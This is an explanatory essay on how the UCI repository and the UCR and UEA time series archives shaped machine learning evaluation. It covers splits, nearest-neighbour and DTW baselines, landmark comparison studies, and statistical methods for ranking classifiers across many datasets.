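# How public benchmark archives drive progress in machine learning: the UCI repository and the UCR and UEA time series archives

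## What a benchmark archive is and how UCI, UCR and UEA began

A benchmark archive is a public collection of datasets that researchers use to test and compare machine learning algorithms. Researchers can run a new algorithm on the datasets and compare its scores with those of earlier algorithms on the same data. One of the earliest archives began in 1987, when David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), started sharing datasets from a file server. Two later archives focus on time series classification. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside (UCR) opened theirs in 2002, and a group at the University of East Anglia (UEA) followed in 2018. Thousands of papers report results on these collections, so an algorithm's reputation often depends on how well it performs on them. The significance of those results depends on how the datasets were assembled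 and what exactly the scores estimate.

### Datasets, splits and scores

A classification dataset is a table of cases, each with measured attributes and a label naming its class. The usual teaching example is Iris, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Aha (1990) summarised it for UCI's users as 150 cases with four numeric attributes and three classes. The cases are flowers, the attributes are the lengths and widths of their sepals and petals, and the classes are species. For Iris, a classifier is a rule that takes a flower's four measurements and returns a species. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from labelled examples.

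A classifier could score well on the flowers it learned from just by memorizing them. Researchers therefore make a train/test split, training the algorithm on one part of the dataset, the training set, and scoring it on the rest, the test set. If a classifier learns from 100 flowers and correctly names the species of 47 of the 50 test flowers, its accuracy is 47/50, or 94%, and its error rate is 6%. Whether 94% is good depends on how common each class is. Iris has equal numbers of each species, so a rule that always gave the same answer would be right about a third of the time. On a dataset where 19 in 20 cases belong to one class, always choosing that class would score 95%.

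Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the error on a test set of n cases as an average:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ the attributes of a test case and yᵢ its label. For the plain error rate, ℓ is 1 when the prediction differs from the label and 0 when it agrees. This "empirical error" estimates the expected error, which is the average of ℓ over unlimited new cases from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test cases played no part in building the classifier, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. With only 50 flowers, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of more than three percentage points. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to flowers from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that concluding the algorithm is good at classifying in general requires further assumptions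 that cannot be justified by the score alone.

### Time series and the nearest-neighbour baseline

The order of the values matters in a time series, whereas the columns of a table such as Iris can be shuffled without losing information. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke et al., 2026) defines a univariate dataset as n cases, each with a target and a single ordered sequence of values over m time points. In a multivariate dataset, each case has d such sequences, called channels. GunPoint, a univariate dataset from the UCR archive, tracks the sideways position of an actor's hand while the actor either draws and aims a replica gun or only points. BasicMotions, a multivariate dataset from the UEA archive, has six channels recorded by a smartwatch's accelerometer and gyroscope, and its classes are resting, walking, running and playing badminton. Time series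 classification is the task of predicting the class from the whole sequence.

The simplest serious method for this task is the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1-NN. It stores the training series, compares a new series with every one of them, and copies the label of the closest. The simplest way to measure closeness is Euclidean distance, which is calculated by subtracting the two series point by point, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018), the guide that accompanies the UCR datasets, gives a short program for this and suggests trying it on the SyntheticControl dataset, which has 300 training series and 300 test series, each 60 points long, in six classes. The program should get 36 of the 300 test series wrong, an error rate of 0.12.

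Euclidean distance compares each point in one series with the point at the same position in the other, so it is a poor way to compare shapes that occur slightly early or late. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 are both flat except for a single spike, and the spikes are one step apart. The Euclidean distance between the two series is √2, but the distance from either to a flat line of zeros is only 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore match either series with the flat line rather than with the other spike.

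Dynamic time warping (DTW) repairs this by letting the time axis stretch locally. It looks for the cheapest way to align two series a and b, where one point may match several points of the other series and the alignment may never run backwards. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i points of a with the first j points of b, starting from D(0, 0) = 0. Then

D(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

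and the entry for the two complete series is their DTW distance. (Some implementations take a square root at the end, which never changes which neighbour is nearest.) For the two spikes the distance is now 0; for a spike and the flat line it is still 1.

Unlimited stretching is harmful because it can match a point near the start of one series to a point near the end of the other. A warping window limits the stretching by allowing points i and j to match only if |i − j| ≤ s. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) express this limit as a percentage w of the series length. At w = 0% no stretching is allowed, so DTW reduces to Euclidean distance, and at w = 100% the alignment is unconstrained. They judge that most problems don't need a window above 20%.

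The best window w differs between datasets, and the UCR maintainers learn it from the training set alone. For each w from 0% to 100%, they classify every training series by its nearest neighbour among the others and count the mistakes. They keep the w with the fewest mistakes, or the smallest such w if several tie. The error rates below are the maintainers' own. The training columns give the leave-one-out errors, and the DTW columns use the learned window.

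| Dataset | Euclidean, training | DTW, training | Euclidean, test | DTW, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.148 | 0.004 |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 0.384 | 0.173 | 0.507 | 0.205 |
| GunPoint | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| BeetleFly | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

On CBF and LargeKitchenAppliances, warping removes most of the errors that Euclidean distance makes. On GunPoint, no warping window did better than zero in training, so the learned DTW is identical to Euclidean distance and has the same test score. On BeetleFly, which has 20 training and 20 test series, DTW made far fewer training errors than Euclidean distance but misclassified one more test series.

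1-NN DTW became the field's standard baseline, which new algorithms have to beat. For multivariate series, one variant forces all channels to share a single alignment, another aligns each channel separately, and a third switches between the two depending on the data.

### Archives, benchmarks, competitions and leaderboards

People use "benchmark" to mean anything from one dataset to a whole website. Freiesleben and Zezulka define a benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset with a split, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, has all four. The problem is to name the digit, the metric is accuracy, and the best model on the leaderboard scores about 99.87%.

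An archive holds the raw material for many benchmarks and may leave out some of these parts. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, two of whom have been UCI librarians, coined the term "benchmark data repository" for a repository that helps people find and use datasets for evaluating models. They decline to say whether such a repository should display a leaderboard, which is a ranking of scores. Someone else can build one for an archive's datasets without the archivists' involvement.

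A competition with a hidden test set differs from a public archive in who can see the test labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a study of more than a hundred contests on the Kaggle platform, explains that competitors usually submit repeatedly and see a public ranking based on one holdout set, while a separate test set, used only once, decides the final order. In the UCR archive, the test labels are in the first column of a file that anyone can download. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that this tempts researchers to choose an algorithm's settings by their effect on the test score, either openly or by presenting them as "default" values. Kaggle also hosts ordinary public datasets, so the distinction is between ways of testing, and one website can offer several.

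### UCI: a shared store

The UCI Machine Learning Repository began as an FTP archive that Aha created in 1987 (FTP is a way of copying files between computers, older than the web). He recalled in UC Irvine's *UCI Machine Learning Repository to Receive $1.8 Million Upgrade* (2019) that he wanted to give researchers on supervised learning a place to share datasets and descriptions of them. He started with a few datasets that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and waited to publicise the repository until it held at least 25.

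By 3 March 1990, Aha's list had 48 databases, totalling 5,884 kilobytes. These included programs that generate artificial data and nine databases that lacked proper documentation. Anyone could copy the databases by logging in with "anonymous" as both name and password, except for three medical databases from an oncology institute in Ljubljana, whose donor had asked Aha to restrict access. Aha wrote in *Summary and List of Correspondents* that the repository's purpose was to let researchers compare their own algorithms with case studies already in the literature. His correspondents came from 11 countries, and he called the repository "at least a partial success".

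Patrick Murphy, Christopher Merz, Eamonn Keogh and other librarians maintained the repository after him. In 2019, when it had 469 datasets, the US National Science Foundation granted $1.8 million to Sameer Singh, Padhraic Smyth and Philip Papadopoulos at Irvine for richer descriptions of the data, links to the papers that use them, and automatic collection of performance figures. A new website followed in 2023, and by November 2026 its home page listed 690 datasets. The repository grew by an average of roughly 14 datasets a year between 1990 and 2019, and has grown by about 30 a year since.

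Aha's rules called for one case per line, commas between values, a question mark for each missing value, and a separate documentation file. They did not cover how to evaluate an algorithm. A few donors supplied their own split into training and test cases. The thyroid databases, for example, each came with about 2,800 training cases and 972 test cases. For most datasets, users decided how many cases to hold back for testing and which ones, so two papers could report accuracies on the same UCI dataset after testing on different cases.

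Where documentation was thin, users could misinterpret even a training and test split supplied by the donor. The final column of the BUPA Liver Disorders dataset was added by its creators only to mark training and test rows. Longjohn and colleagues report that researchers in many highly cited papers mistook this column for the class label and trained classifiers to predict it.

### UCR: one fixed split and three baseline scores

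Keogh moved from general data to time series. According to Dau and colleagues, most papers in the first decade of time series data mining tested their methods on a single artificial dataset that their authors had made, so rival methods were not compared on the same data. Chen, Keogh and colleagues (2015), in *UCR Time Series Classification Archive*, an earlier edition of the user guide, say more bluntly that the archive arose from Keogh's frustration with papers that reported error rates on one dataset and implied that the results would generalise. He and T. Folias released 16 datasets in 2002, using the UCI repository as their model.

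The UCR archive grew to 45 datasets through occasional additions, then expanded to 85 in the summer of 2015 and to 128 in the autumn of 2018. Many of the 2015 additions reflected the research interests of Anthony Bagnall at East Anglia. Before the 2018 expansion, the maintainers asked roughly forty active researchers what they wanted. The researchers agreed on longer series, series of varying length, multivariate data and better information about where the data came from.

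Every UCR dataset comes as two files, one for training and one for testing, and the maintainers publish three error rates for it: 1-NN with Euclidean distance, 1-NN with unconstrained DTW, and 1-NN with DTW and a learned window. Researchers with a background in general machine learning have often criticised the single split, because a score on one split depends partly on luck. Dau and colleagues answer that they kept the split fixed so that results could be reproduced exactly. Suppose one team reports an accuracy from cross-validation, which averages over several random splits, and a second team programs the same method and gets a slightly lower accuracy. The second team can't tell whether it has a bug or unlucky splits. With a single fixed split and a deterministic method such as 1-NN, any difference means that something is wrong. The 2015 and 2018 guides both give an error rate of 0.12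 for the check on SyntheticControl.

This has worked much as intended, though one incident also exposes its weakness. A researcher wrote to the maintainers because his accuracies for 1-NN DTW differed from the published ones, on some datasets by as much as 6%. The method has no randomness, and the maintainers traced the discrepancy to their copy of the data, which had six decimal places while his had eight. Such a small difference could change accuracy by 6% only because some test sets are tiny, and often a single series had been classified differently. An exact score can therefore still be a very imprecise estimate of the expected error. Dau and colleagues call the fixed split a minimum sanity check and leave users free to pool the training and test files and draw new random splits, or resamples.

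Exact comparison also depends on the archive's maintainers. During the 2015 expansion they accidentally swapped the training and test sets of fourteen datasets, and they restored the donors' original order only in 2018. Scores on those datasets are therefore not directly comparable between the two releases.

For some datasets, the train/test split is part of the task. The 2018 release contains two versions of one set of smartwatch recordings, in which four people made six gestures in two sessions some days apart. GesturePebbleZ1 uses the first session for training and the second for testing, so every person appears in both sets. GesturePebbleZ2 uses two people for training and the other two for testing. The error of 1-NN with Euclidean distance rises from 27% on the first version to 33% on the second. Pooling and reshuffling either version would remove the distinction between testing on people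 in the training set and testing on new people.

### UEA: the same design for several channels

By the 2010s, research on multivariate series had the same problems that univariate research had a decade before. Studies used few datasets without saying why they chose them, and others could not easily reproduce the results. The 2018 UEA archive, which Bagnall's group built with the Riverside researchers, applied the UCR design to 30 multivariate datasets, each with a default train/test split. The datasets have between two and 1,345 channels and also vary widely in size. StandWalkJump, a set of heart recordings, has 12 training cases and 15 test cases, while InsectWingbeat has 25,000 of each.

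The founders called the collection a work in progress and hoped to expand it in 2019. The expansion came in March 2026, when Middlehurst and colleagues relaunched the archive as Multiverse, a name not tied to one university. It now has 133 problems, or 147 datasets counting versions with missing values filled in or lengths made equal. The largest has more than 47 million training cases. Few groups can run many algorithms on data of that size, so the maintainers recommend a smaller selection, Multiverse-core, for everyday work. They also recommend it because more than three quarters of the full archive consists of body movements and biological signals such as brain recordings, so an average over all 133 problems mostly reflects how well an algorithm handles those two kinds of data.

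## How the UCI repository made comparison on shared data the norm

When Aha opened the UCI repository, researchers seldom ran different learning algorithms on the same data. *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (Langley, 1988), an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, called such comparisons "rare in the literature" and predicted that they would become more frequent as standard databases arrived. By 2011 the practice was well established. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Of the 148 papers that included experiments, 55 used UCI data.

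Many researchers believe that shared data made the field progress faster. They argue that common data makes results comparable, that comparison reveals weak ideas, that researchers move to the methods that score best, and that those methods also work elsewhere. The argument depends heavily on the last premise, because without it scores could rise for decades while algorithms got no better at anything outside the archive.

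### Langley's experiments and the common task framework

Langley argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for mathematical analysis, so researchers had to study them by experiment, changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect on performance. They can swap the whole algorithm, adjust a setting, or remove a component, much as neuroscientists remove part of a brain to learn what it does. Langley also wanted researchers to compare their results with a "straw man", such as always predicting the most frequent class.

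Researchers can vary the data as well. Langley valued natural datasets because they show real-world relevance, and because success on several of them is evidence that an algorithm is general. But a researcher who downloads a natural dataset can't control its noise or the complexity of the concept behind its labels, and so can't find out which property of the data made an algorithm succeed. Langley thought artificial data was essential for finding that out. The UCI repository mainly made it easier to compare whole algorithms on natural datasets, which was one part of his programme.

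A stricter version of the idea came from language technology. The linguist Mark Liberman calls it the common task framework. According to *Pre-read*, a course handout on benchmarks, he traces it to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in response to the field's loss of credibility. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), lists its parts: a public training set with labels, competitors who try to learn a prediction rule from it, and a referee who scores the rules on test data hidden from the competitors. Donoho considered this the idea from machine learning "most lacking attention in today's statistical training".

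Many researchers compete on UCI's public datasets, but they have the test labels and score their own results. Contests such as those DARPA ran for speech recognition had an independent referee, so their success is weaker evidence that archives drive progress than it first appears.

### Common data and comparable results

If two teams use the same training cases, test cases and metric, a difference between their scores must come from the algorithms or from how the teams ran them. For most UCI datasets, however, teams shared only the pool of cases. Wagstaff wrote that direct comparisons failed in practice because papers differed in their splits, metrics, parameter settings, implementations and reporting. Even the data could differ. Longjohn and colleagues note that several versions of Iris, with different measurements for some flowers, circulated for years.

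Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) measured how far such results can diverge in another field. Their audit, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, covers 152 papers on models that learn from satellite imagery and that others can adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for the same model, benchmark, metric and type of evaluation. The median gap between the highest and lowest figure was only 0.1 percentage points, but it was at least 5 points in 47 cases and at least 10 in 18. Two papers gave the model CROMA scores of 30.1 and 62.2 on the same task of mapping cashew plantations.

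Corley and colleagues can't tell how many of the large gaps are failures to replicate, because the papers leave out details of the procedure. They also suspect that authors copy scores from earlier papers without saying so. If so, some of the close agreement is not independent confirmation. Their audit is strong evidence that published scores on a shared dataset are comparable only if researchers also share a protocol.

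Researchers can avoid the problem by ignoring published scores and rerunning all the algorithms themselves. An archive makes this much easier, since one person can download dozens of datasets in the same format. Some of the best-known studies of UCI data worked this way.

### Holte's one-attribute rules

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, asked how much accuracy a full decision tree learner gains over a rule that uses a single attribute. A decision tree classifies a case by testing its attributes in sequence. Holte compared C4, then one of the best tree learners, with his own program, 1R.

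For each attribute, 1R builds a rule that assigns each value the most common class among training cases with that value. It then keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. 1R first divides numeric attributes into a small number of intervals. On Iris, for example, a rule might divide petal width into three ranges and name one species for each. To prevent 1R from memorising the data with tiny intervals, Holte required nearly every interval to contain more than six training cases of the same class, or more than three on the two smallest datasets.

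He ran both programs on 16 datasets, 14 taken directly from UCI and two altered from UCI datasets. For each dataset, he trained on a random two thirds of the cases, tested on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over 25 random splits. The table gives six of his results in per cent, beside the share of cases in the most common class.

| Dataset | Most frequent class | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
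| Congressional votes | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Mushroom | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Breast cancer (Ljubljana) | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Soybean (small) | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

On average over the 16 datasets, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Most of that gap came from the chess and soybean datasets, and the average difference on the other 14 was 3.1 points. On the breast cancer data, 1R did slightly worse than always predicting the more frequent class, and C4 did not do much better than that.

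Part of the remaining gap came from 1R choosing the wrong attribute. In a second experiment, Holte picked whichever one-attribute rule scored best on the test set. This is not a valid way to classify, but it gives an upper limit on what a better choice of attribute could achieve. The limit was only 2.1 points below C4 on average, and 0.28 points without the chess data.

Holte also gathered the accuracies that other researchers had published on these datasets. He couldn't compare them in detail because the experimental conditions differed, so he took the median for each dataset. The accuracy of a one-attribute rule, trained and scored on the whole dataset, was within 1.3 points of that median on average, again excluding chess. Researchers could therefore estimate a typical published system's accuracy on a dataset by running only 1R.

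These results could mean that the UCI datasets were unusually easy, or that many real problems are easy. Holte investigated where each dataset came from and judged nine of the 16 to be representative, or very likely representative, of problems that arise in practice. Only chess and soybean seemed to have attributes that people had engineered or selected to make learning easy, and 1R did worst on those two. He concluded that the datasets represented a common class of real problems, though not hard ones such as predicting protein structure. He checked how people had prepared the datasets, but this couldn't establish how donors had chosen which problems to send to Irvine, and they may well have preferred problems on which learning had already succeeded.

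Holte's study is good evidence that shared data can expose weak ideas. Researchers had assumed that a learning system should search through large numbers of complex rules, but he showed that on most of their own test problems the added complexity raised accuracy by about three percentage points. His result also suggests that small datasets can't reliably separate two good tree learners, which will usually differ by less than a one-attribute rule and a leading tree learner do. The hepatitis dataset has 155 cases, so each of Holte's test sets held about 52, and an accuracy near 80% on 52 cases has a standard error of more than five points.

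Pat Langley came to think that the comparisons he had encouraged were teaching the field too little. In *The changing science of machine learning*, Langley (2011) complained of "mindless comparisons among the performance of algorithms" that revealed little about why an algorithm worked or how the data affected it. Researchers call these comparisons "bake-offs". To answer those questions, his 1988 editorial had asked for experiments that removed parts of an algorithm or used artificial data. A table of accuracies on natural datasets can show that an algorithm did worse than others, but not whether the idea behind it was bad, the implementation was poor or the datasets didn't suit it.

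### The contest among 179 classifiers

By 2014 the archive was large enough for a much bigger comparison. *Do We Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014) tested 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, most of them from UCI. Because the datasets differed in difficulty, each classifier's accuracy was divided by the best accuracy any classifier reached on that dataset. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, came first, and the best of them averaged 94.1% of the maximum. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training cases, averaged 92.3%. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues called random forests clearly the best family.

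Two years later Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) disputed this in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* They pointed out that the study had no held-out test set, so the cases used to tune a classifier's settings could also be used to score it. The study had also left out runs that ended in an error, which could inflate the average of a classifier that crashed on difficult datasets. Its own significance tests had found no reliable difference in accuracy between random forests and either support vector machines or neural networks.

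The exchange shows how shared data helps researchers correct one another, since the critics could check a prominent claim against datasets and results that were open to everyone. It also shows that even a comparison on 121 datasets may not identify a clear winner. Both papers are now out of date as guides to the best method, and researchers who want a current ranking for tabular data use newer benchmarks such as TabArena.

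### How researchers concentrate on a few datasets

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes high benchmark scores as a form of scientific capital, which researchers seek and others use to rank their work. This gives researchers strong reasons to follow methods that score well, and encourages them to reuse datasets that reviewers already recognise. Benchmarks also let a field agree quickly on what counts as an advance, without waiting for theory or lengthy peer debate.

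Koch and colleagues measured the result on Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. Their analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets in 133 research tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use, then

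G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, three used once each and the fourth seven times. The uncorrected value is 36/80, or 0.45, and the corrected value is 0.60.

By 2020, 0.60 was also the median across tasks. After accounting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, where its direction depended on the details of the statistical model. In most tasks, more than half of the papers used datasets built for a different task, and the dominant datasets came from a few elite institutions.

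Later measurements also show that use is uneven, but not that it always becomes more uneven. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that as many papers used the top 5% of computer vision datasets as used all the others combined; for language datasets, it was the top 10%. Corley and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.51 across 401 geospatial benchmarks, with no steady rise after 2023. Yet 35% of the papers they could assess used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. Even when a few benchmarks are far more popular than the rest, most pairs of papers may have none in common, so a high Gini coefficient doesn't mean that a field can compare its results.

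Datasets also lose popularity as researchers adopt others. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that the number of papers using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, peaked in 2022. Use of MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, which test language models on general knowledge and mathematics, has risen sharply since 2023.

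These figures all describe which datasets researchers use. The evidence that researchers also move to the algorithms that win is more historical. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, drew on interviews, archives and computational analysis to argue that benchmarking helped deep learning crowd out other approaches. They compare the outcome to planting a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces diversity. When accuracy is the only score, an approach gets no credit for being easier to explain or using less energy. According to Wagstaff, Langley made a similar complaint in a 2011 retrospective, that UCI drew effort toward classification and regression (predicting numbers) and away from other learning problems. Researchers do seem to follow winners, but the benchmark also determines which ideas can compete.

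### Whether what wins works elsewhere

The statistician David Hand doubted that small improvements on standard datasets meant much outside them. His *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from the 1930s, with the best published result on each of ten datasets. On a diabetes dataset, always predicting the more common class gives an error rate of 35%. Linear discriminant analysis reduced this to about 22%, and the best method to about 20%. The simple method therefore achieved roughly 85% of the best method's improvement, and a larger share on the other nine datasets.

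Hand argued that the last few percentage points of accuracy are fragile. Anyone who chooses an algorithm by its benchmark score assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the training cases, that the labels are correct and that the metric reflects how serious different mistakes are. In practice, all three assumptions often fail. In Hand's example of bank loans, a decision tree started with an advantage over a linear rule, which faded as the population of customers changed over several years. If errors from such changes are larger than the gap between two algorithms, the benchmark winner may not be the better choice.

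Wagstaff objected that researchers rarely interpreted their results in terms of the field the data came from. Only one of the 148 experimental papers in her ICML survey did so, and 34 used only UCI data, synthetic data or both. "Legions of researchers have chased after the best iris or mushroom classifier", she wrote, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. She also criticised averaging accuracy across datasets, because 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want 99% or more. She wanted researchers to measure consequences instead, such as money or lives saved.

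Her survey shows that authors seldom looked for practical benefits, not that there were none. The mushroom data could help someone develop a good general algorithm even if no mycologist ever used the resulting classifier. Longjohn and colleagues, who curate the UCI repository, defend benchmarks as a sanity check and a first step before tests in the real world. On that view, the archive's value depends mainly on whether algorithms that do better on it also tend to do better on new problems.

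One learning method can be better than another on average over the problems people actually face, even though the no-free-lunch theorems state that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, explains that the theorems require, roughly, that a problem and its exact opposite be equally likely, whereas real problems come from physical laws and living things and have far more regularity than random data. But an archive is good evidence that one method is better on real problems only if its datasets resemble those problems, and nobody drew the UCI datasets at random from any defined population. Hernández-Orallo adds that researchers who choose their own test problems may in effect be measuring their method's best case.

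The strongest evidence that models that rank high on one dataset also rank high on others comes from image classification. Moritz Hardt reviews it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Models that rank higher on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, also tend to rank higher on ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings hold on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies differed between the two datasets, so Hardt regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

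This supports the premise for image classifiers, where successive designs differed by large margins. The premise is harder to support for the small tables in the UCI repository, because the margins Holte and Hand found were often only a few points. The stability also does not extend to every kind of benchmark. Hardt notes that when language model benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

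### Influence and causation

The UCI repository is influential. UC Irvine counted more than 38,000 citations of it between 1998 and 2019, and estimated that the site had 24 million visitors in 2018. These figures measure how much the repository is used, not how much it advanced research. A researcher may cite it because reviewers expect results on it, and might have invented the same algorithm without it.

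Much else changed in the same years, so the timing doesn't settle the question either. Koch and Peterson argue that AI's most dramatic progress came after outside funders began setting the agenda and imposing narrow tests in the late 1980s, and largely because they did. But they also attribute the rise of deep learning to larger datasets and faster computers, so it is hard to say how much benchmarking contributed. Evaluation became more common outside machine learning too. Hernández-Orallo cites a survey of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, where the share of papers with no evaluation fell from more than 60% in 1987 to 20% in 2011. Some of the change that people credit to UCI may have been part of a wider shift in how computer scientists worked.

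Growth in a field may also lead people to build archives for it. Aha started the repository with datasets that a fellow student had collected, so at least some researchers were gathering test data before it existed.

Showing that an archive speeds up progress would require knowing how the same field would have developed without it. The nearest practical substitute is to compare similar research areas that received archives at different times, adjusting for differences in funding, computing power and number of researchers. Progress would have to be measured on data from outside the archives. Otherwise the benchmark would be both the supposed cause of progress and the measure of it, and tuning algorithms to the benchmark would count as progress. Researchers could collect new datasets in each area, rerun old and new algorithms on them with equal computing budgets, and check whether improvement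 accelerated after the archive opened. Even control areas that never had an archive would need these reruns. In geospatial modelling, for example, published scores are too hard to compare to show the rate of progress.

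## How results on many datasets become a ranking

Running several algorithms on every dataset in an archive produces a table of scores, with a row for each dataset and a column for each algorithm. Usually no algorithm scores best on every dataset, so researchers need a rule for turning the table into one ranking and a way to tell real differences from chance. Most comparisons on the UCR and UEA archives follow a method from Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), which reviewed five years of ICML papers and found no established procedure. The method condenses hundreds or thousands of scores into one small diagram, but the order of the algorithms in it can change when someone adds another algorithm or leaves out some datasets.

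### Ranks instead of accuracies

The simplest summary is each algorithm's average accuracy. Demšar advised against it because accuracies on different datasets may not be comparable. A one-point gain means something different on a dataset where every algorithm scores 99% than on one where they all score 60%. One extreme result can also outweigh modest results on many other datasets.

He recommended ranking the algorithms on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and then averaging the ranks. If algorithm j has rank rᵢⱼ on dataset i, its mean rank over N datasets is

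Rⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

Tied algorithms each get the average of the places they occupy. Demšar's worked example compares four versions of the decision tree learner C4.5 on 14 UCI datasets. One version uses fixed settings, and the others tune m (the fewest training cases allowed in a leaf), cf (which controls pruning), or both. The scores are AUC, which is 1 when a classifier places every case of one class above every case of the other, and about 0.5 when it orders them at random. The table shows the scores on five of the datasets, with one row for each version and its ranks in brackets.

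| Version | Adult (sample) | Breast cancer | Iris | Lymphography | Mushroom | Mean rank, all 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 0.763 (4) | 0.599 (1) | 0.936 (1) | 0.775 (4) | 1.000 (2.5) | 3.143 |
| m tuned | 0.768 (3) | 0.591 (2) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.838 (3) | 1.000 (2.5) | 2.000 |
| cf tuned | 0.771 (2) | 0.590 (3) | 0.916 (4) | 0.866 (2) | 1.000 (2.5) | 2.893 |
| Both tuned | 0.798 (1) | 0.569 (4) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.875 (1) | 1.000 (2.5) | 1.964 |

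Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. Tuning C4.5's parameter m raised its AUC by 0.063 on Lymphography and by 0.005 on Adult, but moved it up one place on both datasets.

If the k algorithms were equivalent, each would have an expected mean rank of (k + 1)/2, which is 2.5 here. The Friedman test measures how far the observed mean ranks are from that value:

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

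For the four versions of C4.5, χ² is 9.28. Demšar converts it to a less conservative statistic, F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²), which is 3.69. If the algorithms were equivalent, F would exceed 2.85 only 5% of the time, so he concluded that at least some of the four versions differ. The Friedman test doesn't show which ones, so researchers then compare each pair with a post-hoc test.

### Testing each pair of algorithms

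Demšar originally used the Nemenyi test, which treats two algorithms as significantly different if their mean ranks are at least a "critical difference" apart:

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The constant q depends on the number of algorithms and the significance level. For four algorithms at the 5% level it is 2.569, so the critical difference on 14 datasets is 1.25. The average ranks of the best and worst versions of C4.5 differ by only 1.179, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair, even though the Friedman test detected a difference among the four versions.

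For comparing only two algorithms, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences between the two scores on each dataset by size, ignoring sign, then adds up the ranks of each algorithm's wins. C4.5 with m tuned beat plain C4.5 on ten datasets, lost on two and tied on two. Its wins were mostly larger than its losses, so the rank sums were 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at the 5% level, so the difference between the two algorithms was significant. The Nemenyi test had not detected this difference in the same scores.

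Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, explained how such conflicts arise. Mean ranks depend on every algorithm in the table, so the verdict on A and B depends on the others too. They tested seven classifiers on 54 UCI datasets and looked at one pair, naive Bayes and a variant called hidden naive Bayes. There are ten ways to choose two more classifiers from the remaining five. In seven of the resulting groups of four, the mean-rank test found a significant difference between the pair, and in three it did not. The Wilcoxon test uses only the two algorithms' own scores, and gave a p-value of 0.0002 whichever others were present. (A p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the algorithms were really equivalent.)

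Benavoli and colleagues recommended replacing the mean-rank test with the Wilcoxon test or the weaker sign test, which only counts wins. Dau and colleagues report that the UCR maintainers made the same change, replacing the Nemenyi test with pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

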